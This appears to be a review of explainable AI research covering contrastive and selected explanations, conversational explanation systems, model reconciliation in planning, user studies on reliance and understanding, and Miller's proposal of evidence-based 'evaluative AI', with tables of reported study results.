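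A system can at least state the foil, whatever method it uses. Jacovi and colleagues warn that people reading an explanation tend to assume a foil, which may not be the one the explanation addresses. A user who expected a beetle and read "It has no stinger, so it isn't a bee" would see that the system had answered a different question.

### Do selected explanations help people?

In their song recommender experiment, Kulesza and colleagues found that explanations that covered all the causes but got some wrong improved people's understanding more than correct but incomplete ones, although people trusted the system less. They concluded that completeness mattered more than correctness, which is a reason to be careful about leaving causes out. They advised designers to be correct, be complete and avoid overwhelming the user, but Miller notes that the last aim conflicts with the other two.

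This is less of a problem for contrastive explanation than it seems, because Kulesza's team measured how well people understood the recommender as a whole. People need to know about most of a system's causes to learn how it works, but not to learn why it chose one song over another. A system that always gave the shortest contrastive answer might satisfy its users while teaching them very little about how it worked.

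Lai, Zhang and colleagues tested selection by preference in *Selective Explanations* (2023). Their system collects people's views on a small set of examples, then shows only the parts of a model's reasoning that the recipient is likely to find relevant. In one of their studies, the views came from a panel of similar users. Selective explanations reduced people's over-reliance on the AI and improved both the decisions they made with it and their opinion of it. But some of the benefit came from letting people add their own input rather than from the selection. Asking a user what she thinks matters may make her think harder about the decision, whatever the system then shows her.

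In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), the system predicts how a person would probably answer, uses that answer as the foil, and explains how its own reasoning differs. Compared with explanations of the AI's choice alone, these contrastive explanations significantly improved people's own decision-making skills without making their decisions less accurate. Skill improvement is a demanding test, because people can accept good advice for a long time without getting better at the task. The study also suggests a use for foils that Miller's definition doesn't cover, since a system can correct a likely mistake before the user asks about it.

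### Misleading people with real causes

A contrastive explanation leaves out whatever the fact and foil have in common, which is sometimes what the user most needs to know. Suppose a lender's model starts every applicant at 70 points, takes off 15 for living in a certain postcode and 10 for a short job history, and approves anyone with at least 50. An applicant with both penalties scores 45 and is refused. Her neighbour, who also loses 15 points for the postcode but has been in the same job for years, scores 55 and is approved.

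If the applicant asks why the lender refused her but approved her neighbour, the correct answer is her job history. That answer leaves out the postcode because they share it, although without the postcode penalty she would have scored 60 and been approved. She may well conclude that the postcode didn't matter, because people expect a cooperative speaker to mention anything important. A lender could therefore hide the penalty without saying anything false by always comparing applicants with their neighbours.

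Selection by preference carries a similar risk. If users expect a spider classifier to look at legs, a system that follows their preferences will mention legs whenever they contributed at all, and may leave out a web in the background that contributed more. People's habits of selection would make this worse. Cimpian and Salomon, whom Miller cites, argue that people tend to explain things by their inherent features and overlook their history. People asked why they find spiders scary are more likely to mention the legs than a parent's fear of spiders, even though studies show that such fears run in families. A system that copied this habit would tend to cite what is visible in the image and neglect what happened in training.

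Stating the foil would help the loan applicant a little, because she would know that the lender had compared her with her neighbour. To discover the postcode penalty, however, she would have to ask a different question, such as why the lender refused her but approved someone with an equally short job history in another part of town.

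## How do AI systems explain in conversation?

The applicant can ask a second question only if the lender's system can hold a conversation. Researchers were already trying to build such systems in the 1980s. Expert systems of the time could answer "how?" or "why?" by printing the rules they had applied. Gilbert (1989) reported in *Explanation and dialogue* that these printouts helped engineers debug a program but were of little use to most users. They were long and repetitive, and were not tailored to what the user already knew.

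Alison Cawsey's EDGE was an early attempt to improve how AI systems explain in conversation. As Miller describes it, EDGE kept a model of each user's knowledge of the topic and level of expertise. It asked some users directly whether they knew a term, and inferred what users knew from their requests for clarification. EDGE planned an explanation a little at a time, so that each reply could change what came next, and it handled an interruption as a small separate dialogue. Cawsey tried it on only a few people and didn't compare it formally with anything else.

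Gilbert doubted that such models could be very precise. A typical exchange provides enough evidence to tell a novice from an expert, but not much more. He thought the user and the system should arrive at an explanation through negotiation.

Later work on explaining machine learning mostly left out conversation. Miller hypothesizes that this was because of the type of model. Rule-based programs were already fairly readable, whereas researchers who worked on neural networks first had to simplify models that nobody could read. Interactive explanation also involves pursuing goals, such as getting someone to understand a circuit, and researchers who built goal-based programs would have seen the connection more easily.

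### When an explanation turns into an argument

In *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Madumal, Miller and colleagues (2019) wanted to base a model of explanatory dialogue on what people actually do. They collected 398 explanation dialogues from journalists' interviews, chatbot transcripts, question-and-answer sessions on Reddit and Supreme Court transcripts. They labelled each part by hand, for example as a "why" question, an explanation or a counterargument, and worked out which types tended to follow which.

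The resulting protocol sets out what each person can do at each point:

| What has just happened | What can happen next |
|---|---|
| The explainee has asked a question | The explainer answers it or asks for clarification |
| The explainer has given an explanation | The explainee accepts it, asks a follow-up question or disputes it |
| The explainee has disputed the explanation | The explainer agrees, argues back or explains further |
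| The argument has ended | They return to the explanation or finish |

An explainer can also start without being asked. One explanation can contain several arguments, and a question on a new topic starts a new dialogue.

To test the protocol, Madumal's team had 14 people play *Ticket to Ride*, a game about building railway routes, with help from a software agent. The agent used the opponent's moves and gaze to predict their plans. A hidden researcher followed the protocol to put these predictions into words, while the players believed they were chatting with the agent. In one dialogue, a player rejected a prediction and insisted that the opponent was heading for El Paso. The agent agreed, because the opponent was now looking there, and predicted a new route.

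Of the 101 dialogues, 96 fitted the protocol. In the other five, players made moves in an order that it didn't allow, such as starting an argument straight after a follow-up question. The 96 matches are weaker support for the protocol than they seem, because one of the two speakers in every dialogue was deliberately following it. The study also didn't measure whether the players understood the predictions any better. Walton would have had the explainer test the players' understanding, but here they only had to say that they understood.

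The chatbot transcripts contained almost no arguments, although the interviews and court transcripts contained many. People may not have expected a chatbot of that time to defend itself.

### Telling users only what they have wrong

A system with a model of the user's beliefs can work out which of them to correct. In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2017) applied this idea to planning programs. They argued that people often find a plan puzzling because their model of the task differs from the program's, and that the program should therefore suggest changes to the person's model until its plan looks like the best one available.

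Suppose a rescue robot carries a first-aid package down a corridor, which takes ten minutes. Its operator thinks it could have crossed the hall in four minutes or taken the lift in six. The robot's model differs from hers in three ways: rubble blocks the hall, the lift is broken, and the robot's battery is at 60% instead of 90%. If the robot tells her only about the rubble, she will wonder why it didn't take the lift. Once it also tells her the lift is broken, the corridor becomes the best route in her model too. The battery level doesn't change which route is best, so the robot can leave it out.

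*Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024) defines an explanation as an update to the user's model that makes the robot's best plan the best plan in her model too. Finding one means searching through the facts the robot could tell her. The 2017 method looks for the smallest update, which here contains two facts.

If the operator had asked why the robot didn't cross the hall, mentioning the rubble would have been enough of an explanation. Miller objected to calling the method contrastive because it contrasts two models instead of a fact and a foil. *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) treats the foil as implicit. On that reading, the robot has to rule out every better plan because it doesn't know which one the operator has in mind.

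Several updates may tie for smallest, and the same survey reports that users don't value them equally. For example, if a locked door and a flood each block the hall, either fact would justify taking the corridor instead. But an operator who has the key and hears only about the door may unlock it, even though the flood still blocks the hall.

The method also needs a good model of the user's beliefs, which Gilbert thought would be hard for systems to get. Two people can also agree on the facts but want different things from a plan. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) instead lets the user add her alternative as a constraint, much as the degree planner did for the student, so the program doesn't need a model of her reasons for preferring it.

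### Asking a classifier questions

Slack, Krishna and colleagues (2022), in *Explaining Machine Learning Models with Interactive Natural Language Conversations Using TalkToModel*, built a system for people who have a classifier but don't know which explanation method to use or how to read the result. Someone might ask what would happen to the predictions for patients over 30 if their body mass index (BMI) rose by 10. TalkToModel answers in three steps:

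1. A language model translates the question into a command, which here selects the patients, raises their BMI and asks for new predictions.
2. The system runs the command on the classifier.
3. It puts the results into a ready-made sentence.

In this case, the share of patients the classifier predicts to have diabetes rises from 53.2% to 69.9%. The user can then ask "what if they were twenty years older?" because the system can look up which group they were discussing.

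When a user asks which features matter most, TalkToModel runs SHAP and several versions of LIME. It then slightly alters the features that each method ranks highest and chooses the explanation whose top features change the prediction most. This is a practical response to the disagreement problem, but by default the user sees only the chosen explanation and doesn't learn that the methods disagreed.

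Slack's team compared TalkToModel with a popular dashboard where users click through tabs to find explanations. The participants were 45 healthcare workers and 13 people with graduate-level training in machine learning. Each answered five questions with one tool and five similar questions with the other.

| | Dashboard | TalkToModel |
|---|---|---|
| Healthcare workers: questions answered | 74.7% | 86.2% |
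| Healthcare workers: accuracy on those | 66.1% | 91.8% |
| Machine-learning group: questions answered | 73.8% | 93.9% |
| Machine-learning group: accuracy on those | 62.5% | 100% |

The median time per question also fell from 159 seconds to 76. These are large improvements, but participants had the tool in front of them, and a typical question was whether glucose mattered more than age for a particular patient. The study shows that conversation makes it much easier to look up facts about a model, but it doesn't show what people still understood after they stopped using the tool, or whether they made better decisions.

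Newer systems use a language model to write the reply as well as interpret the question. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) takes a chart produced by an explanation method and has a language model describe it to the user. This is more flexible than filling in templates, but it adds another opportunity for error because the description may misrepresent the chart, which may itself misrepresent the classifier.

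### Does conversation improve decisions?

*Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (He, Aishwarya and Gadiraju, 2025) reports an experiment in which 306 people judged whether loan applicants were creditworthy. They decided each of ten cases alone, then saw advice from an AI that was right 70% of the time and could change their decisions. One group received advice without explanations. The other groups could use the same five explanation methods through a dashboard, a chat with buttons to choose from, or a chat in which GPT-4 chose the method and wrote the answer.

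| | No explanation | Dashboard | Button chat | GPT-4 chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average time (minutes) | 22 | 34 | 52 | 62 |
| Correct final decisions | 62% | 65% | 67% | 63% |
| Switched to the AI's answer after disagreeing | 31% | 57% | 58% | 57% |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and every group did worse than it would have by always following the AI. A fifth group, whose chat also drew attention to the factors participants had relied on, scored 64%. Explanations did make people much more willing to follow the AI, including when it was wrong. When participants started with the right answer and the AI disagreed, they kept their answer 57% of the time without explanations, 29% with the dashboard, and 23% with the button chat.

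In their abstract, He and colleagues write that conversation can improve users' understanding, but their test did not support this. People who used the button chat did not report significantly better understanding than people who used the dashboard. On an objective measure, the GPT-4 group did significantly worse than the other groups that received explanations.

That objective measure is questionable, however. It compared the three features participants said had influenced their own decision with the features SHAP ranked highest for the AI. Someone who understood the AI but thought it was using the wrong features would have scored badly.

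Other studies have found that explanations can make people less critical. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people who saw only the AI's predictions were fairly good at telling when to rely on them. People who also saw a language model's explanations relied on the predictions more, but the increase was at least as large for wrong predictions as for right ones, so they were no more accurate overall.

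The opposite happened in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), where participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. With a language model's explanations, they agreed with 89.2% of its correct answers and recovered from 47.5% of its wrong ones. Both figures were the highest for any form of support in the study, and only this group exceeded the model's accuracy of 60%.

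A plausible reason for the difference is that readers can check an argument about an LSAT question against the question itself. A loan application doesn't contain the answer, so an explanation of the AI's decision gives them little to check. Neither 2026 study tested this directly, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes the findings on explanations and reliance as conflicting.

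### Can a language model adapt to the explainee?

An AI system can hold a conversation without adapting to the other person. In *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues*, Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model can explain in line with the theory of co-construction, by monitoring how well someone is following and adjusting the help (scaffolding). They analysed results from 277 people who had up to 15 minutes to learn about the board game Quarto, black holes or the sleep cycle from Llama 3.1, a model released in 2024. They instructed one version of the model only to explain the topic, and gave the other definitions of monitoring and scaffolding as well, with instructions to use both.

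With the longer instructions, the model asked more questions to check what people knew, and participants sent it 9.3 messages on average instead of 8.2. This seems to have improved understanding in some cases, but the model adapted inconsistently and tended towards monologues under both sets of instructions.

Even with the longer instructions, its replies averaged 12 sentences of about 18 words, or roughly 200 words. Wachsmuth and Alshomary (2022), in *Mama Always Had a Way of Explaining Things So I Could Understand*, analysed 65 filmed conversations in which experts explained topics such as blockchain to people ranging from a child to a fellow expert. The experts' turns averaged 44 words. Speech differs from text, but an explainer who uses 200 words per turn has fewer chances to notice that the other person is lost.

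Newer models are much more capable than Llama 3.1 and may adapt better. The study was also about general topics, for which a language model's training data includes many good explanations. It is harder for a model to explain its own decisions, because the reasons it gives may not match what produced the answer.

### Satisfied users may not understand

In *Beyond Satisfaction*, Shymanski, Brue and Sen (2025) compared useful explanations with *placebic* ones, which look like explanations but contain nothing new. Their 189 participants had to choose the best age for people to start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. They practised on ten cases and then took a test on ten more without help.

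After each practice case, everyone saw the correct answer, and two of the three groups also received an explanation. For someone who should wait until 70, the placebic explanation was that claiming at 70 would bring the most benefits in the long run. The useful explanation, which the researchers called *actionable*, was that this person would live a long time and should therefore claim later to get larger monthly payments. Only the actionable explanation gives a reason that people can apply to another case.

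| | No explanation | Placebic | Actionable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average error in practice (years) | 3.23 | 3.36 | 2.95 |
| Average error in the test (years) | 2.87 | 3.05 | 2.52 |

The group given actionable explanations made significantly smaller errors in the test than the group given placebic ones, but both groups were equally satisfied with the AI agent. A researcher who asked only about satisfaction would have concluded that the explanations were equally good.

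The actionable explanations had a modest benefit. Compared with no explanation, they didn't reduce test error by a statistically significant amount (p = 0.07), but they did significantly increase the bonuses that participants earned for accuracy. People who did better in the test tended to think that the practice had prepared them well (r = −0.39 with error) and that the explanations had helped (r = −0.32), but satisfaction with the agent was almost unrelated to performance (r = −0.07).

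To test understanding, researchers should take the explanation away and ask new questions, as Scriven recommended. If an applicant learns from the lender's system that her short job history led to the refusal, a researcher could ask her what the system would decide about someone with a longer job history, and then run the system to check her answer. Miller and colleagues used a test of this kind with 120 people who watched AI agents play the game StarCraft II. They measured how well participants could predict an agent's actions separately from how much participants trusted the agent or liked its explanations.

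A good study also needs a group that gets no explanation and a group that gets a placebic one, to separate the effect of the explanation's content from the effect of getting any answer. If people will use the explanation to make decisions, some of the AI's advice should be wrong, as it was in the loan study, because otherwise researchers can't tell blind trust from understanding. They must also check that the explanation describes the system accurately, because an applicant who learned a false account of a decision would pass any test based on that account.

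### Running out of time

An explanation may fail even when both people are honest and doing their best. *Why Trust in AI May Be Inevitable* (Truong, Puranam and Tsetlin, 2025) gives the example of an engineer who has to explain a random forest, a classifier in which many decision trees vote, to a doctor. The doctor knows about seeking second opinions, so the engineer would do well to start there. But he may start with the mathematics and run out of time before he thinks of a better approach.

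Truong's team represent the explainer's knowledge as a network of N_R concepts, of which the explainee already shares N_K. The explainer tries one concept after another until he finds a shared one, from which he can build a path to the thing he wants to explain. If every concept is linked to every other, the expected number of attempts is:

E(T) = N_R / (N_K + 1)

With 100 concepts, the formula gives 50 attempts if they share one, 20 if they share four and 10 if they share nine. Each additional shared concept saves less time than the one before. The formula has no threshold beyond which explanation becomes dramatically easier, although Truong and colleagues describe one.

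The explainee doesn't know how many concepts she shares with the explainer, and each failed attempt lowers her estimate. Suppose she starts out thinking any amount of overlap is equally likely. She then gives the first attempt a 1/2 chance of success, the second 1/3, the third 1/4 and the fourth 1/5. If understanding is worth 10 to her and she values the effort of each attempt at 2, the fourth attempt has an expected value of 10 × 1/5 = 2, which doesn't exceed the effort, so she stops after three failures. If they share ten of the explainer's 99 other concepts, three attempts will all fail about 72% of the time. Stopping is reasonable given what she knows, even though an explanation was available.

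The model proves that this can happen, but how often it happens depends on the assumptions. Truong and colleagues regard a fully connected network as the best case for the explainer, because he can move from any concept to any other. But he is also searching blindly, since he learns nothing from a failed attempt about which concept to try next. Real knowledge has more structure, so an engineer who learns that he is talking to a doctor can guess at hundreds of things she knows and hundreds she doesn't. If each question ruled out half of the remaining concepts, seven questions would be enough for 100 concepts. This is why EDGE asked users what they knew, and monitoring serves the same purpose in co-construction.

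Other assumptions make explanation too easy. In the model, one shared concept is always enough, the explainee accepts any chain of reasoning from it, however long, and the explainer already has a correct path to what he is explaining. Truong's team think that AI systems come close to these ideal conditions because they can put tacit knowledge into words. But one language model added two numbers by one method and described a different one, so it lacked a correct path to what it was explaining.

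Truong and colleagues conclude that people may always have to trust AI systems in some cases where explanation fails. The doctor can instead reject the advice. If she accepts it, she needn't trust it blindly, and Truong and colleagues also recommend that AI systems build track records that people can verify independently. A record of how often the random forest has been right about patients like hers would help her decide whether to use it, although she still wouldn't know why it reached this diagnosis.

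## How far has the account changed explainable AI research?

In 2017, Miller and colleagues complained that explainable AI researchers rarely used what other fields knew about explanation and rarely tested their explanations on people. The team's count of papers on a workshop reading list gives a rough baseline for judging what has changed since. The workshop's organisers had invited people in the field to suggest papers, and Miller's team had suggested none.

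Only one of the 17 on-topic papers was credited with an algorithm based on social science, and it was a survey of programs that solve new problems by recalling similar old ones. Three of the 17 were reviews or position papers with nothing to test. Of the other 14, four had tested their explanations on people.

Four of the on-topic papers included experiments, but none of them cited research on how people explain. Five others drew on such research but included no experiments.

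### From findings to a checklist

*Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans* (Suh, Hurley and colleagues, 2025) estimates that the 2017 count gained about 15 citations in 2018–2019 and about 100 in 2023–2024. Researchers who cite Miller often treat his findings as a list of properties a good explanation should have, then argue that their method has them. For example, the developers of the degree planner LLMxMIP call its explanations "selected", although one of them gave eight reasons.

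*Explainability Framework for Policy-Aware Autonomous Agents* builds more of Miller's account into its software. Its program schedules hospital nurses under 20 policies and adds penalty points whenever a schedule breaks one. Leaving a shift two nurses short adds 7 points, and ignoring a nurse's preference adds 3. When a user asks about an assignment, the program works out what would have happened without it and reports the bad result. If a nurse called Zelda prefers day shifts, the program might report that taking her off the day shift would have gone against her preference.

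The paper uses a limited kind of contrast, in which the foil is the opposite of what happened, so "why did the car take road A?" means "why did it take road A instead of not taking it?" Miller's foil is a particular alternative that the person has in mind, such as road B. The researchers asked people for feedback on the program's explanations, which is a weaker test than asking them to predict what the program would do next.

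The paper assigns the cognitive process to the explainee, but its software follows Miller's version by comparing the two schedules and picking the event to report before the user sees anything.

*iLLuMinaTE* writes feedback for students in three stages, called causal connection, explanation selection and explanation presentation. The first two come from Miller's cognitive process, but presentation replaces his third part, evaluation by the explainee. The sequence therefore ends before the student evaluates the feedback.

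The term "causal connection" also overstates what this stage does. The system uses LIME or a similar method to find which of a student's habits, such as how she watches course videos, most affected a model's prediction that she would pass or fail. The results describe the prediction but don't show that changing a habit would help her pass, although the finished text advises her on what to change.

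The selection stage gives a language model instructions based on research on explanation. Under one set, the model should prefer causes that are abnormal, recent and within the student's control, and choose an explanation that meets all three criteria. Neither the instructions nor the experiments behind the criteria establish what to do when the criteria conflict.

In a study of 114 university students, participants preferred *iLLuMinaTE*'s explanations to those of standard methods 89.52% of the time. The language model had also turned the results into concise advice, so the theories of selection may account for only part of this preference. The students were also judging explanations of imagined performance in courses they hadn't taken.

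Researchers have misreported the 2017 count too. Suh and colleagues write that none of the 23 listed papers included empirical testing, but Miller's team had recorded five that did, four of them on topic.

### How many papers test their explanations on people?

Suh and colleagues searched the Scopus database and found 18,254 papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned explainable AI or a similar term. Only 253 of these also contained a phrase such as "human experiment" or "user feedback". They reviewed those 253, set aside 16 as off topic, and found that 128 had tested explanations on people. That is 54% of the 237 on-topic papers and 0.7% of all 18,254.

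The lower figure is almost certainly an underestimate. Suh's team did not review the other 18,001 papers, and their search phrases left out "user study", a common name for this kind of test. It would have missed an abstract like that of *iLLuMinaTE*, which mentions a "user preference study". Suh and colleagues argue that even if the true number were ten times higher, the share would be only 7%. But the smaller reviews they cite found much higher shares:

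| Papers reviewed | Tested on people |
|---|---|
| Workshop reading list, 2017 | 4 of 14 (29%) |
| Explainable AI for programs that learn by trial and error, 2021 | 8 of 25 (32%) |
| Papers from leading AI conferences, 2023 | about 1 in 5 of 300 |
| Scopus search, 2025 | 128 of 18,254 (0.7%) |

These samples differ too much to show a trend, but none had a majority of papers that tested explanations on people. Some of the tests Suh's team found were also poor. Thirteen papers didn't report how many people took part, and several relied on two or three experts. Others asked only whether an explanation seemed explainable, or compared it with one that had grammatical errors or obvious flaws in its logic.

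Papers that cited the 2017 count don't seem to have tested their explanations on people more often than other papers did. Eleven of the 253 papers cited it, and six of those had run such tests, about the same proportion as among the rest. Eleven papers is a small sample, and the search favoured papers that mentioned human evaluation. Miller's team had not asked for an experiment in every paper. They accepted indirect tests for early work and thought purely computational problems were worth studying. Still, Miller's vocabulary has spread much further than the practice he wanted it to encourage.

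### Evidence instead of an answer

By 2023, Miller was also worried that people often paid little attention to the explanations they got. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!*, Miller (2023) argued that many decision-support systems should stop recommending an answer and defending it.

Miller compares two friends who both have good judgement. Bluster always tells you the right decision and then justifies it, while Prudence asks what you plan to do and gives you the evidence for and against it. Most explainable AI works like Bluster, but only three of more than 100 people preferred Bluster when Miller polled the audience at a talk.

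Miller thought a recommendation tends to fix people's attention on one option and gives them little help if they prefer another. Contrastive explanation doesn't solve this, because an answer to "why A rather than B?" supports A and counts against B, even if B is a good choice. Miller therefore came to describe contrastive explanation as persuasive.

He called his alternative *evaluative AI*. His example is a tool that helps a doctor diagnose a skin lesion, with seven possible diagnoses:

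1. The tool highlights the likely diagnoses, which in this case are three of the seven.
2. The doctor chooses one to examine, such as basal cell carcinoma, a type of skin cancer.
3. The tool shows the evidence for it (the lesion's colour, its position on the back, scarring and occasional bleeding) and against it (an asymmetric shape, itching and a recent change of colour).
4. The doctor examines other diagnoses if she wants to, and then decides.

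Miller based this on research by the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that experts use intuition to narrow their options to a few, then look for evidence about each in turn. Miller also cites a study of trainee anaesthetists by Jenny Rudolph. Trainees who fixed on their first idea did poorly, and those who kept an open mind about everything did little better. The trainees who did best jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it.

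Evaluative AI, which Miller proposed in 2023, changes what has to be explained. In his earlier account, the thing to be explained was usually the system's own decision, such as the label "spider". In evaluative AI, it might be a patient's symptoms, and the doctor works out their cause with the system's help. Much of the cognitive process therefore moves from the explainer to the explainee. The paper on policy-aware agents was wrong about Miller's original account, but its version is close to his 2023 proposal.

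Miller kept more of his earlier work than the title suggests. He declared explainable AI dead only for some decisions, mainly important ones for which a person is accountable and has time to explore the options. He thought recommendations might still work best for decisions made in large numbers. He also wrote that explanations should still be contrastive, selected, interactive and causal. His original list had "social" instead of "interactive", and a finding that probabilities matter less than causes instead of simply "causal".

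Contrast remains useful because the doctor can compare any two diagnoses, including two that the system rates as less likely. The system still selects by filtering out unlikely options, but the doctor chooses which of the others to examine. Miller acknowledged that people who ignore explanations may also ignore evidence, and that weighing several options will probably take more effort than reading one recommendation.

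### Does evidence work better than a recommendation?

Other researchers have since applied the idea to several kinds of decision. *Visual Evaluative AI* (2024) presents working software for Miller's skin-lesion example. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) uses the idea in a clinical case study, and *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) applies it to helping people report illegal content online.

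Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, ran the first controlled comparison. They asked 302 people to judge whether the prices of 12 houses were low, medium or high, using six features such as age and location. The system measured how strongly each feature x supported a price h:

weight of evidence = log [P(x | h) / P(x | not h)]

Suppose 60% of high-priced houses are new, compared with 20% of other houses. Being new then has a weight of log(0.6/0.2) = 1.10 in favour of a high price. If 30% of high-priced houses and 60% of others have no fireplace, the lack of one has a weight of log(0.3/0.6) = −0.69. If the system treats the features as independent, it can add the weights to get 0.41, which slightly favours a high price.

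One group saw the model's recommendation and the evidence about that price. A second saw the same evidence but not the recommendation. A third saw evidence about all three prices and no recommendation, which is closest to Miller's proposal. The Brier score in the table squares the gap between how confident people were and whether they were right, so a lower score is better.

| | Recommendation and its evidence | Its evidence only | Evidence for every price |
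|---|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.29 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Agreed with the model when it was wrong | 74% | 54% | 53% |
| Disagreed with the model when it was right | 18% | 41% | 24% |
| Average time (minutes) | 17.9 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The third group had significantly better Brier scores than the other two and took no longer. But the researchers had chosen houses so that the model was wrong about half of them, which favours any design that makes people rely on the model less. If people kept agreeing and disagreeing at the same rates with a model that was right 90% of the time, they would wrongly follow or wrongly reject it in 23% of cases with a recommendation, and in 27% with evidence for every price. The two designs would have equal error rates if the model were right about 76% of the time. People might behave differently with a better model, but the advantage depends on how often the model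 is wrong.

Evidence can mislead people too. Le's team gave the same task to another 95 people and asked them to explain their choices. For one house, all the evidence about a medium price supported it, and there was strong evidence against a high price. Everyone who saw this evidence chose "medium", but the correct answer was "high".

*An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (Kornowicz, 2024) found no such benefit. Its 375 participants estimated the probability that each of four individuals earned more than the median income, based on 20 facts about them. One group could click buttons to see evidence for and against. This design is closer to Miller's proposal than that of the house-price study, because he wanted people to get evidence when they asked for it.

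| Help available | Brier score | Average time per estimate (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.200 | 41 |
| Recommendation | 0.173 | 41 |
| Evidence | 0.185 | 56 |
| Recommendation and evidence | 0.201 | 57 |
| Evidence on request | 0.230 | 52 |

Evidence on request had the worst average score, close to the 0.25 that people would get by always answering 50%, but the differences in score were not statistically significant. Only 57 of the 91 people in that group opened both kinds of evidence every time, so Miller was right to worry that people might ignore it. He had in mind experts making important decisions, which the experiment did not test, and the model was only slightly better than people working alone.

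Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, looked at how much evidence people required before saying yes. Their 290 participants saw sets of 16 words and judged whether a particular theme was present, sometimes with help from an AI that was right 70% of the time. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. The researchers also calculated each person's threshold:

c = −½ [Z(H) + Z(F)]

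H is the share of real themes that the person accepted, F is the share of false ones, and Z converts each share into a distance from 50% on a normal curve. Someone with no bias toward accepting or rejecting themes has a c of 0. Someone who accepts 50% of real themes and 2.5% of false ones has a c of about 0.98, which means they need a lot of evidence to accept a theme.

Compared with having no AI, a recommendation lowered the threshold by 0.19, and a recommendation with an explanation lowered it by 0.34. When people could explore the evidence without a recommendation, it fell by 0.09, which was not statistically significant. They also took longest, at 48.5 seconds per decision compared with 28.9 for a recommendation alone.

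Benk and Miller call the lower threshold a hidden bias. But the baseline threshold of 1.16 was very cautious, so the recommendations moved people closer to neutral. Whether that is harmful depends on which mistake is worse. An investigator who might accuse an innocent person has good reason to stay cautious, but a doctor checking for a dangerous disease may do better with a lower threshold.

Two experiments with medical staff tested related designs, although neither design showed staff the evidence for and against each option. Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, gave 35 clinicians 12 simulated cases of injured children and limited their time. An AI summary of the patient's information did not significantly improve decisions compared with no AI, but a summary with a recommendation did. The two kinds of help did not differ significantly. The cases were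 also emergencies, whereas Miller designed evaluative AI for unhurried decisions.

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) tested 228 critical care physicians on difficult cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A panel of five experts had already rated every possible treatment.

| Advice | Physicians who chose a top-rated treatment |
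|---|---|
| None | 47.1% |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% |
| Options to avoid | 42.9% |

No kind of advice was significantly different from no advice, but a single recommendation was significantly better than a list of options to avoid. Physicians would have chosen a top-rated treatment only 31.8% of the time if they had always followed the recommendation. Many adapted it instead, for example by accepting the advice about fluids but changing the drugs that raise blood pressure. When the recommendation was poor, treatments close to it were much more likely to be top-rated than treatments further away.

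Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that disagreeing with the advice led the physicians to reconsider the case. If so, experts can treat a recommendation as a hypothesis to test, much as the best anaesthetists treated their first idea.
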